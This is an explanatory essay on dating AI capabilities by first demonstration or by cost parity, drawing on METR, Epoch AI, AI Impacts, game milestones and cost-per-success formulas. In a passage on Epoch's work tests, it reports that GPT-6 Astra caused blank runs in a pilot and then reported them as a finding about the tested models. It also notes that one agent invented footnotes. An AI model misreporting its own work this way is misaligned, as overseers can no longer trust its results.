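# First Demonstration or Cost Parity as the Date of an AI Capability

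## The two dates and what they are used for

The date of an AI capability is the date from which some AI system can do a stated piece of work to a stated standard, such as beating a chess master or fixing a software bug that would take an engineer an hour. Forecasters use a series of these dates to estimate how fast AI is improving and when it will reach higher levels. Governments and companies use them to judge how long they have to prepare.

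People who agree about the facts can still disagree about the date of an AI capability, because performance depends partly on money. Many current systems do better on a hard problem if they work on it for longer, or if they try it many times and their operator keeps the best answer. The earliest success may therefore cost far more than a person would have charged. *First demonstration* is the earliest date on which anyone shows an AI system reaching the stated skill level, regardless of cost. *Cost parity* is the earliest date on which an AI system does the task to the stated standard for no more than a person would charge.

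Suppose a translator charges $400 for a day's work translating a long contract from German into English well enough for the client's lawyers to accept it. In March of one year, a laboratory demonstrates for the first time that an AI system can do the job, at a cost of $5,000. In September of the following year, a newer system reaches cost parity by doing it for $400. These figures and those below are invented.

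| | March, year 1 | September, year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one attempt | $1,900 | $260 |
| Cost of checking one attempt | $100 | $100 |
| Share of attempts good enough | 40% | 90% |
| Cost per success | $5,000 | $400 |
| Cost ratio | 12.5 | 1 |

*Cost per success* is the expected cost of getting one acceptable translation, including failed attempts and checking. If the attempts are independent and the checker catches every bad one, it equals the cost of an attempt plus its check, divided by the share of attempts that are good enough. In March that is $2,000 divided by 0.4, or $5,000. The *cost ratio* is cost per success divided by what a person costs for the same task, so parity is a ratio of 1. The *parity lag* is the time from first demonstration to parity, here the eighteen months from March to September of the following year. Two people may agree on every number in the table and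 still date this capability eighteen months apart, because one uses first demonstration and the other uses parity.

The two dates reflect two ways of measuring an AI system. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, explains in a note on metrics that an evaluator can set spending at a high level and report the score, usually where the curve of score against spending has flattened out. Or the evaluator can fix a target score and report the least spending that reaches it. This least spending can be tracked over time, using the cheapest system that exists at each point. Before the first demonstration, nobody knows of any amount that would be enough. At the first demonstration there is a finite figure, and at cost parity it has fallen to the human wage. Cost parity can therefore never come first, and the lag between the dates is zero when the first success is already cheaper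 than a person.

METR adds that the score at high spending is not well defined if the curve never flattens. In that case, "at any cost" means, in practice, whatever somebody was willing to spend.

### Where each date is in use

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents tracks first demonstrations. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR told the philosopher Toby Ord that its headline horizons were meant to show the best a model can do regardless of cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord worries that the trend could become "the Formula 1 of AI performance",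 a record of what is possible rather than what is practical. People who wanted to use a capability would then have to wait longer for its cost to fall.

Forecasters often include a cost condition in the milestone itself. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, looked back at a set of forecasts for 2025 whose participants had also given dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as "unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Half of the participants expected it by 2030. One expensive demonstration could in principle show that machines are better than human workers, but not that they are cheaper. So a forecaster who extends METR's trend line to the point where AI can do everything, and uses that year as the date for high-level machine intelligence, has switched from the date of first demonstration to the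 date of cost parity.

Ord thinks the switch could matter a good deal outside forecasting. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) he considers the first AI systems that work at human level. If they cost much less to run than human labour, their owners can deploy them at once at a large profit and spend it on computing power to run more copies, which earn more profit. If they cost more, policymakers can watch demonstrations and safety researchers can study the systems before the economy changes much. On this view the parity lag is a period of warning, so its length is worth knowing. But a buyer who needs a dangerous task done only once may not care that the system costs more than a human worker.

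### Which costs count

Developers pay a *training cost* to produce a model and an *inference cost* to run it, which they pay again for every contract the model translates. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for training and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The training figure covers more than the models Anthropic released. Denain and Wu, also writing for Epoch AI, point out that the final training run follows a long process of running experiments, generating data and training models that are never released.

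Cost parity compares the human wage with the cost of inference plus checking. Training cost is excluded because the developer pays it once for all users and tasks, and there is no sensible way to assign a share of it to one German contract. Customers still pay some of it through prices. On Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic took $4.5 billion in revenue against that $2.7 billion of inference, so customers paid on average about 1.7 times what it cost to run the model. Parity therefore comes slightly later when it is dated from customer prices than from the developer's costs.

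The two dates can differ because some ways of improving a model make each use more expensive. When a developer trains a model on more data with more computing power, every later use benefits, and the first success at a task may well be cheap. When the model improves by thinking for longer, each use costs more. Ord gives the example that an operator can spend 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy one. He argues that AI progress has been shifting towards this kind of spending, which would make expensive first demonstrations more common. Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that the cost per use can be high at first but disputes that it stays high, since the price of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly.

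### Other dates someone might choose

Public release is the easiest date to look up, but it need not fall between first demonstration and cost parity. A laboratory can publish an impressive result months before it sells the system, and users sometimes discover that a product already on sale could do a job nobody had tried it on. Outsiders can check a capability from the release date, but the checking takes time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models near the *frontier*, the best performance any AI system has reached at a given time, and METR warns there that a measurement may come some time after release or not at all.

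Reliable performance is a more serious alternative. A translator who got six contracts in ten wrong would not stay in business, and many people would not say that the March system "can translate" in the ordinary sense. But the date of reliable performance depends on the success rate an evaluator picks. In May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR gave a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. The model's horizon at 50% success is longer, because METR fits a curve in which the success rate falls as tasks get longer. So AI reached three-hour tasks earlier by the 50% standard than by the 80% one.

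Reliability does not need its own date, though, because the other two can account for it. Where a checker can spot a bad result cheaply, failures only raise the cost per success, which cost parity already includes. Where a bad result does harm before anyone notices, as an error in a contract might, the standard has to include a success rate, such as "an acceptable translation at least 95% of the time". First demonstration and cost parity then both refer to that stricter task.

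Wide use usually comes last and is the hardest to link to a single capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, and that 88% of organisations had adopted AI in some form. These figures cover a whole family of products, so they don't show when AI translation of contracts became normal, and many single tasks have no adoption figures. Adoption also depends on regulation, habit and trust, so a late date for wide use may be weak evidence of what the technology could do.

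That leaves first demonstration and cost parity. Both are facts about a system and a task, and a patient evaluator could in principle establish either by experiment. They differ only in whether spending is limited.

Economists and historians of technology have long worked with more than one date too. In the 1930s Joseph Schumpeter separated invention, innovation and diffusion, and Grubler (1997), in *Time for a Change*, illustrates them with nuclear power. *Invention* is the first demonstration that something is feasible. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago showed in 1942 that people could control a chain reaction. *Innovation* came sixteen years later, when the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began to generate commercial electricity. *Diffusion* was the later spread to more than a hundred American reactors, which supplied about 20% of the country's electricity. Grubler cites an analysis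 of several hundred major innovations that found a typical gap of fifteen to forty years between invention and innovation.

First demonstration is the same as invention, and wide use is diffusion. Cost parity is close to innovation, but commercial use can come before parity. A customer with a deal closing at nine might pay $5,000 for the March translation at two in the morning, which would be a commercial use at twelve and a half times parity. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, applies the older scheme of invention, innovation and diffusion to AI. He treats language models as the invention and products such as AI code editors as the innovation, and stresses that the gap between models and useful products is wide.

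### Speed, takeoff and jumps

People usually want to know how quickly AI moves from one level of skill to another, which requires at least two dates.

The *human skill range* on a task runs from a beginner to the best human performance. In *The range of human intelligence*, AI Impacts, a project that studies past technology for clues about AI, conservatively puts the chess range at a rating of about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion. The *crossing time* is how long AI takes to get from the bottom of the range to the top, or between two stated levels inside it. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800. For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, finds that AI took more than thirty years to get from beginner to superhuman play.

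These numbers became interesting because of an argument that the human range is tiny. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a scale of intelligence that puts the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point. The argument is that human brains are nearly identical in design, so the engineering effort separating a dull person from a brilliant one must be small, and AI will pass through the gap quickly. AI Impacts replies that the differences between people are weak evidence about engineering effort either way. Harmful mutations make some brains work worse than others, but the ease of breaking a random part of a machine is little evidence of how hard the machine is to improve. AI's slow crossings of the human range in games count against a narrow range, though AI Impacts notes that most of its cases are board games and general intelligence may behave differently.

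*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The term has no settled definition, and *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Bostrom's period starts when AI gains an ability, whatever that ability costs, while Christiano's definition depends on output, which a system too expensive to use will hardly change.

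Progress can be very fast without a *discontinuity*, which is a jump in performance equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) shows how to calculate the size of the jump. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, which is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. A measure that has doubled every month for years, and doubles again this month, is rising extremely fast but has no discontinuity. Davidson can therefore hold, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), that a takeoff might take less than a year without any break in the trend.

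The size of a jump depends on the measure. AI Impacts finds that nuclear weapons were worth about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy released per weight of explosive. They did not clearly improve the cost-effectiveness of explosives, though the evidence on that is weak.

AI capabilities have the same ambiguity. Two analysts might study AI translation from the level of a first-year student to that of the best professionals, one dating each level by first demonstration and the other by cost parity. If cost parity comes eighteen months after first demonstration at every level, their timelines will have the same shape, with the second eighteen months later. If the lag is short for easy work and long for the hardest, they will disagree about how long AI took to cross that range, and one may see a sudden jump where the other sees gradual progress. How much of a disagreement about the speed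 and abruptness of AI progress comes from the choice of date alone?

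## Finding the date of first demonstration

The date of first demonstration seems easier to find than the date of cost parity because it doesn't require knowing a price. But people who agree on the history can still disagree about the date by nearly a decade if they define the capability differently. For example, some would say computers became better than people at chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Others would say 2006, when the best program's rating first passed the best human's.

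To avoid this, anyone dating a demonstration has to settle five things before looking at the evidence:

1. the task, down to the version of the game or the kind of document
2. the skill bar, which is the score, rating or quality that the system has to reach
3. the success rate, or how often it has to reach the bar
4. the test conditions, such as how much the system can see, how fast it may act and how many attempts it gets
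5. the human comparison, meaning whose performance sets the bar

The date of first demonstration is the date of the earliest result that meets all five criteria. Raising the bar, requiring a higher success rate or tightening the conditions can only move the date later or leave it unchanged, because any result that passes the stricter test also passes the looser one. Changing the task or the human comparison can move the date either way.

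Finding the last failure also helps. If systems failed a test one year and passed it the next, the date is accurate to within a year. If nobody ran the test before the first success, an earlier system might have been able to pass it, so the first success gives only the latest possible date.

AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* (2022) lists most of a series of short studies, written in October 2020, on when machines first matched beginners and top humans at various tasks. For each task, the researchers looked for evidence of how well each group performs, and then for the first machine to match it.

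| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Crossing time | Evidence for the top date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 years | A program's rating passed the best human rating |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 years | Six draws with the world champion |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 years | A match win over the top-ranked player |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 years | A 5–0 win over a strong professional |
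| ImageNet image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years | Fewer errors than one practised person |

Go took at least ten times as long as image classification, and disputes about dates could not eliminate a gap that large. But the evidence in the last column varies a lot in strength, and some crossing times would change considerably if the researchers had made one of the five choices differently.

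### Which task

StarCraft is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates beginner-level play to 1998, when the original game came out, because people who write StarCraft programs gave him the impression that a program could have beaten a new player from the start. The program at the top of the range, DeepMind's AlphaStar, played the sequel, StarCraft II, which came out in 2010. If Korzekwa had counted only the sequel, crossing the human range could have taken at most about eight years.

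Ellis's later study, *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, shows the same problem in poker. In limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet, the University of Alberta's Polaris narrowly lost to two professionals in 2007 and beat a team of them in 2008. In two-player no-limit hold'em, where players can bet as much as they have, Carnegie Mellon's Libratus beat four professionals by a wide margin in 2017. Another program, Pluribus, beat professionals at the six-player version in 2019. The date when AI first beat professionals at poker is therefore 2008, 2017 or 2019, depending on the version of the game.

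Sometimes the task changes unintentionally between one end of the range and the other. Ellis finds that AI took 14 years to go from a beginner's standard of text summarising to an average one. The beginner-level program of 2005 picked out important sentences from a text and copied them. The average-level program of 2019, Google's PEGASUS, wrote new sentences, which is harder. The 14 years therefore include both improvement at one task and a change to another.

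### Where the range begins and ends

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers used for a yearly contest from 2010. A program could guess five categories for each picture, and it scored if any of them was right. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts researchers estimated how an untrained person would do by taking the test themselves and asking a few friends to try it. Five people had error rates between 11% and 26%, with a median of 19%. The winner of the 2012 contest, a neural network called AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%. For the top of the human range, AI Impacts used the 5.1% error rate of the better of two people who had practised on the categories. A program reached 4.5% in 2015.

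Five acquaintances working without a time limit are weak evidence of how well a beginner performs. The worst had an error rate of 26%, about the same as the winning program in 2011, and the best had 11%. Ellis sets the beginner threshold at about twice the practised person's error rate, or roughly 10%, and says AI reached it in 2013. Depending on which acquaintance represents the beginner, AI reached beginner level in 2011, 2012 or 2013.

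The two studies also disagree about the top of the human range. AI Impacts puts it at a 5.1% error rate. Ellis considers that rate "average" and calls a program superhuman only when it makes half as many errors, which one did in 2017. Programs took four years to cross the human range by Ellis's thresholds, from 2013 to 2017, and three years by AI Impacts' thresholds.

Either way, the human comparison is a single person who classified 1,500 pictures, so luck alone could move the error rate by about a percentage point in either direction. The 4.94% that a Microsoft program scored in February 2015 is therefore too close to call, while the 3.6% that Microsoft reached that December is clearly better than the person's score. Both results date from 2015, so the year is the same whichever one is used. A more awkward objection, from a reader who commented on Ellis's study, is that people wrote the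 ImageNet labels, so a perfect score means perfect agreement with the labellers. Ellis cites research that found about 6% of the labels to be wrong. AI showed in 2015 that it could match the labels more often than a practised person, which is a narrower achievement than seeing better than people.

In chess, the uncertain date is when machines first reached beginner level. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) sets that level at a rating of 800 and dates it to 1957, using a graph in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Another graph shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. Neither graph gives sources. AI Impacts chose the later date so that any error would make the human range look narrower, and still estimated that machines took 49 years to cross it. Starting in 1950 would add about seven years. AI Impacts' other chess estimate, roughly forty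 years, is shorter because it covers only the climb from 1300 to 2800.

### What a match proves

Many of the well-known dates come from matches, because newspapers report matches and people remember them. A match shows that a program can win, but not that it would win most of the time, which is what people usually mean when they say that a machine is better than the champion.

AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to 2006 instead of 1997 because Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov did not establish that it had the higher rating. In 2006 a program called Rybka had a rating of 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers, against 2851 for Kasparov, the highest-rated human. Ratings summarise many games, so they are much better evidence of a success rate than a single match, though comparing them assumes that the computer and human lists use the same scale. Using the 1997 match as the date would cut the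 crossing time from 49 years to 40.

For Go, Grace had a match and something extra. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, over three games in May 2017. In October DeepMind announced a new version that had won 89 games out of 100 against the May version. On the rating model that chess and Go players use, odds multiply. If the May version had beaten Ke Jie in only 11 games out of 100, the October version would have been exactly level with him:

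(89 ÷ 11) × (11 ÷ 89) = 1

So the October version was better than Ke Jie if the May version could have beaten him in more than 11% of games. That is a fairly safe assumption, because a player with an 11% chance in each game would win two or more games out of three only about 3% of the time. Three games, though very few, are therefore enough to support the date of 2017.

The date for draughts is much less secure. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) uses 1994, when the program Chinook took the world title from Marion Tinsley. The two had drawn six games when Tinsley withdrew because of pancreatic cancer. Chinook never beat Tinsley, who was far stronger than any other human player, so AI Impacts concludes only that it was close to his level. The case for 1994 would be stronger if the program were compared with the second-best human. Proof that a machine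 could match any opponent came only in 2007, when Jonathan Schaeffer's team worked out a way of playing that guarantees at least a draw from the opening position. Using that date would lengthen the crossing from about 38 years to about 51.

The conditions of a match can matter as much as its length. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) uses as its main example the series that AlphaStar won against two professionals. One of them, TLO, was playing a faction he did not specialise in. In all of these games AlphaStar could see the whole map at once, except for the areas that the game hides from every player, while a human has to move a camera around it. When DeepMind made a version that also had to move a camera, the other professional, MaNa, beat it.

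Speed was the bigger argument. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 commands a minute to MaNa's 270. But AlphaStar's fastest bursts came in battle, with perfect accuracy, while MaNa's came early in the game, when he was flicking between groups of units and achieving very little. Korzekwa went through 15 games between professionals and could not confidently say that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 useful commands a minute in combat. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more, over five seconds, in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa thinks it probably won through speed.

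| What AlphaStar did | Date |
|---|---|
| Beat a professional who was playing an unfamiliar race | 12 December 2018 |
| Beat a strong professional at his own race, with a view of the whole map | 19 December 2018 |
| Lost to the same professional when it had to move a camera | 24 January 2019 |
| Beat 99.8% of human players | October 2019 |

The figure in the last row comes from Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019). By then DeepMind had been testing AlphaStar anonymously against ordinary online players, with a camera view and a speed limit that it had agreed on with professional players.

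Which row counts as the first demonstration depends on the conditions we set, and those have to follow from what the date is for. Korzekwa argues that we already know computers are fast, and that the interesting question is when they make better decisions than people. On that view, the December 2018 wins come too early. But a win through speed is still a win, so December 2018 is the right answer for someone who wants to know when a machine could win by any means.

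### Benchmarks and real work

Most work, unlike a game, has no winner, so researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, and compare the scores of AI systems with those of people. Readers may then mistake the first human-level score on a benchmark for the first demonstration that AI can do the job the benchmark imitates.

GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from a wide range of American occupations. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark came out. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, then gave AI agents three tasks from his own job. One agent rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of its results differed from the original's. Another wrote an article with so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again.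 A third, which had to move a finished article onto a publishing platform, made up the footnotes. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) explain the gap by the fact that such benchmarks are built from well-defined, self-contained tasks, unlike jobs. They would not take a high score on GDPval as evidence that AI could do a digital profession from end to end.

Epoch AI has since turned Ho's exercise into a regular test. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the checklist that Epoch applies to its staff, on which 100% means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over. The top models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and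 Bye 2026) calls that a failed task, since a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the blank answers as a discovery about those models.

The next round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), came out on 17 November. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. The two newest, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Dating "does an Epoch researcher's work" from the benchmark index would have given too early a date and hidden a large difference between the two models.

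The November result depends on who the models are compared with and which tasks are included, though. When Hong compared the models with a contractor instead of an employee, two Claude models reached the human level on one task, the analysis of a data centre. That task therefore already has a date of first demonstration, but only if the standard is a contractor. Epoch also drops tasks that AI can do. Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. A test that keeps only unsolved tasks will keep showing AI below the human level, so the dates of first demonstration have to be found from the tasks that were removed.

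Low scores on large collections of work need the same care. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported that the best agent in a test of real freelance projects completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. The agent failed at freelance work in general, but October 2025 is the latest possible date of first demonstration for the few projects it completed.

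### Results that stay private

AlphaStar beat MaNa on 19 December 2018, but DeepMind kept the result secret until 24 January 2019. During those five weeks, an outsider relying on public evidence would have concluded that no program could beat a strong StarCraft professional. A five-week delay makes no difference to a crossing time of twenty years, but it would matter a good deal for capabilities that move from one level to the next in a few months.

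The date can be much harder to establish for older cases. A poker program called ORAC reportedly beat professional-level players in private tests in 1983. It then mostly lost to champions at the 1984 World Series of Poker, and nobody officially documented how good it was. Ellis therefore dates above-average play at limit hold'em from 1997, using a program whose play is on record, and counts 18 years to the unbeatable program of 2015. If ORAC was as good in 1983 as reported, the crossing took 32 years.

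This problem is worst for beginner dates, because few people test weak programs against weak players. Ellis found that researchers tested poker programs almost entirely against professionals and other programs. Early Go programs did not enter human tournaments and had no ratings, so Grace can say only that they passed beginners some time before 1987. The evidence that draughts programs had reached beginner level by 1956 is a television demonstration and a rise in IBM's share price. A beginner date that is too late makes the crossing look quicker than it was, so the figure for Go is a minimum.

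It is sensible to record both the date the system performed the task and the date outsiders could first see the evidence. Unpublished successes can only move the performance date earlier.

### How much someone chose to spend

The main weakness of first demonstration, even when all the evidence is public, is that the definition ignores cost. Every demonstration has a budget, and a larger one might have produced the same result sooner.

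The date of a first demonstration depends partly on how much the developer spends on building the system. DeepMind trained AlphaStar for an additional week between its matches against TLO and MaNa, and in training games the later versions beat the earlier ones 94% of the time. The version that lost to MaNa in January, which used a camera, had only as much training as the versions that played TLO. Korzekwa suspects that this was one reason for the loss. If he is right, the date on which a program with a camera could beat a strong professional depended partly on how much computing time DeepMind gave it. He also thinks that the news in 2016 that DeepMind was working on StarCraft II led some of the people he surveyed to forecast an earlier date.

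Running the system also costs money. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports a test of office tasks on which the cost per task ranged from about $0.04 for the cheapest model to over $31 for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came first, fully solving 3% of the tasks, but an evaluator with a limit of a few dollars per task would have had to exclude it. OpenAI's December 2024 result on the ARC-AGI puzzles also depended on heavy spending, and the cost of running the best chess and Go programs varied enormously.

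The date of first demonstration can depend on how many attempts the budget allows. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The invented translation system of March had a 40% chance of producing an acceptable contract, at $2,000 for each attempt and its check. It fails a 50% standard if only one attempt is allowed, so the capability has no date yet. With two attempts the chance is 64%, and with six it is just over 95%. A client willing to pay up to $12,000 could therefore say in March that AI translates contracts reliably, provided that the checker can recognise a good translation. The test conditions should state how many attempts are allowed and any spending limit.

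Effort by the person running the test works the same way. Ho spent between 30 minutes and an hour on each of his three tasks, and says he could have done much more to improve the results. He chose not to because he wanted to see how useful AI was to him in ordinary use. His failures are good evidence of that usefulness, but weaker evidence that no one could have got the agents to succeed.

Both a date of first demonstration and a failed test should therefore be reported with the amount spent. If scores were still rising at the highest budget anyone tried, an older system might have passed if more money had been spent on it, and the date could be too late by however long it took the developers to find a cheaper way.

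## Finding the date of cost parity

Anyone dating cost parity has to settle the same five things as for a first demonstration, and then compare the cost per success with the human cost. Four quantities are enough in simple cases:

- *a*, the cost of running one attempt
- *k*, the cost of checking one attempt
- *p*, the chance that an attempt is good enough
- *w*, what a person would charge for the task

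If attempts are independent, it takes 1/*p* of them on average to get one success, and each costs *a* + *k*. Cost parity is therefore the first date on which

(*a* + *k*) ÷ *p* ≤ *w*

In practice, the work goes like this:

1. Find out what a qualified person charges for the task.
2. Run each available system several times on a sample of such tasks, and record the cost and the share of acceptable results.
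3. Work out what the checking costs, including the checking of attempts that fail.
4. Calculate the cost per success for every system and keep the lowest.
5. Repeat this for earlier systems, at the prices of the time, until none of them meets the standard for *w* or less.

The date of cost parity is the date of the earliest release or price cut that satisfies the condition. Cost parity can therefore occur on a day when no AI system has improved.

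### When checking costs more than the model

The cost of checking is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear on the AI provider's bill. Suppose a small model translates the German contract for $2 an attempt and gets it right one time in five, and someone who reads both languages must check each attempt for $100. (These figures are invented, like those for the March and September systems.) An acceptable translation then costs ($2 + $100) ÷ 0.2, or $510, so the model has not reached parity with the translator, who charges $400. Running the model accounts for only $10 of the $510, so even a free model with the same success rate would cost $500 per acceptable translation. With a $100 check and a $400 fee, no model can reach parity until at least a quarter of its attempts are good enough.

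*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a firm that gives a task to AI when the computing, including retries, plus human review and correction costs no more than having a person do it. If review and correction take 60% as long as the task itself, the computing can cost at most 40% of the wage for the task. If they take as long as the task, AI does not reach cost parity however far the price of computing falls.

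Instead of retrying until an attempt succeeds, the client could pay for one attempt, check it, and hire the translator if it is bad. That costs *a* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*w* on average, which is no more than *w* exactly when (*a* + *k*) ÷ *p* is no more than *w*, so both policies give the same parity date. The one-attempt policy is useful because attempts are often not independent. A model that misreads a clause once may misread it every time, and retrying would then never end. One of the cost estimates for OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses the one-attempt method. As METR describes it, the estimate adds the cost of a single attempt, an expert's review and, for the share of attempts that failed, a person's time to do the work.

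### Missed errors and fixed costs

The simple condition holds only if the checker catches every bad result. Suppose the person checking the September system's translations misses one bad translation in ten. Out of 1,000 attempts, the client receives 900 good contracts and 10 bad ones, so about 1.1% of the contracts received are bad. If a bad contract costs the client $20,000 on average, missed errors add about $220 per contract. The total rises from $400 to about $615, because the other costs are spread over 910 contracts instead of 900. If 1% of the human translator's contracts contain an error of the same size, the human cost rises to $600, and the system is close to parity again. Finding a parity date for work where errors are expensive therefore requires error rates for both the person and the machine.

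Infante, a software engineer, applies similar reasoning to a firm that translates books. A human translation of a 5,000-sentence book costs $18,000. A machine translation is nearly free, but reviewing it costs $6,000 plus the cost of redoing the bad sentences, and every bad sentence that reaches print loses the firm $50 in future business. Reviewed machine translation starts to save money when the machine gets a little over 35% of sentences right. Without review, even 90% accuracy leaves 500 bad sentences, which lose the firm $25,000, more than the human translator would have cost. Unreviewed translation becomes the cheapest option only when accuracy is in the high 90s. Infante calls the $50 figure "totally arbitrary", and a higher one would raise the accuracy needed without review still further. AI with a reviewer and AI alone therefore reach parity at different dates, and anyone giving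 a date should say which they mean.

A firm that starts using an AI system also pays once for integration, such as connecting the system to its files and teaching staff to use it. Unlike training, integration is the buyer's own cost for this task, so it belongs in the calculation. If it comes to *F*, and the system does *N* tasks before the firm replaces it, each task carries *F* ÷ *N*. With both additions, the condition becomes

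(*a* + *k*) ÷ *q* + *dL* + *F* ÷ *N* ≤ *w* + *hL*

where *q* is the share of attempts that the checker accepts, *d* is the share of accepted results that are bad, *h* is the share of the person's results that are bad, and *L* is the loss from each bad result.

Suppose a translation agency pays $20,000 for integration, and a newer system has cut the cost per success to $300. The agency saves $100 a contract, so it needs 200 contracts to recover the integration cost. With the same model on the same day, an agency with 1,000 contracts has reached parity, while one with 100 has not.

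### The MIT study of computer vision

Fixed costs can delay parity across a whole field. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues studied computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They chose 420 tasks from a US government database that a vision system might do, such as inspecting products for damage, and asked people who knew the jobs how accurate the work had to be. They then estimated the cost of adapting an existing model to each task and running it for five years, and compared that with five years of pay and benefits for the workers who did the task in firms of different sizes.

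Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in American non-farm businesses. Automation would have saved firms money on only 23% of that pay. The researchers priced a graphics processor at $0.34 an hour, so running the systems cost very little. The obstacle was the cost of engineering, which they put at $1,765,000 to build a system and about $243,000 a year to maintain it.

One example in the study is a bakery where five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year, spend 6% of their time checking that ingredients are fresh. Automating the task would save about $14,000 a year. Counting only engineering costs, spread over five years at the study's 5% discount rate, a bakery would need roughly 220 bakers for the system to pay for itself.

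The researchers also tried more favourable assumptions. Changing one cost at a time raised the 23% figure to at most 33%. With free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, it rose to 49%. If a single system could do each task for the whole country, it rose to 88%. The estimates are least reliable for the roughly 40% of tasks that needed more than 95% accuracy, because the data behind the cost model stopped at 95%.

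The main change since then is that a firm often doesn't need to build its own system. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a follow-up from the same MIT group, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) note that firms increasingly start from general models that already do a task to some standard. When that standard is high enough, a firm avoids most of the cost of building a system and pays mainly for integration and checking. Svanberg and colleagues had considered this possibility but doubted that general models would entirely replace specialised ones. One manufacturer in their case studies wanted to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs, and no general model was likely to have been trained on enough images of them.

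Li and colleagues found that automation was worthwhile for 10.8% of vision-task pay if each firm built its own systems, and for 99.6% if one system served the whole economy, which they treat as an upper limit. The two studies model costs differently, so the drop from 23% to about 11% doesn't mean that automation became less attractive. Most of the 10.8% was partial automation, with people doing the rest of the task. Only 2.4% was worth automating fully, because going from good to near-perfect accuracy is disproportionately expensive. A firm may therefore first profit from using AI on a task well before AI can do the whole task for less than a person.

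The date of cost parity is by definition the earliest one, so in practice it is when the largest user, or a service that many firms share, reaches parity. Small users may reach it much later. In a summary for Brookings, a think tank, members of the MIT team expected a burst of automation where it was already cost-effective, followed by a slower phase in which automating other tasks would depend on cheaper systems or new business models.

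### Cost-of-pass

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct published version of the cost-per-success calculation. It defines a model's *cost-of-pass* on a problem as the expected cost of getting one correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it is right. If a model never gets a problem right, its cost-of-pass is infinite. The paper also estimates what a human expert would cost for each kind of problem by multiplying the time the expert needs by an hourly rate. The *frontier cost-of-pass* is the lowest cost available for each problem, whether from a model or the expert.

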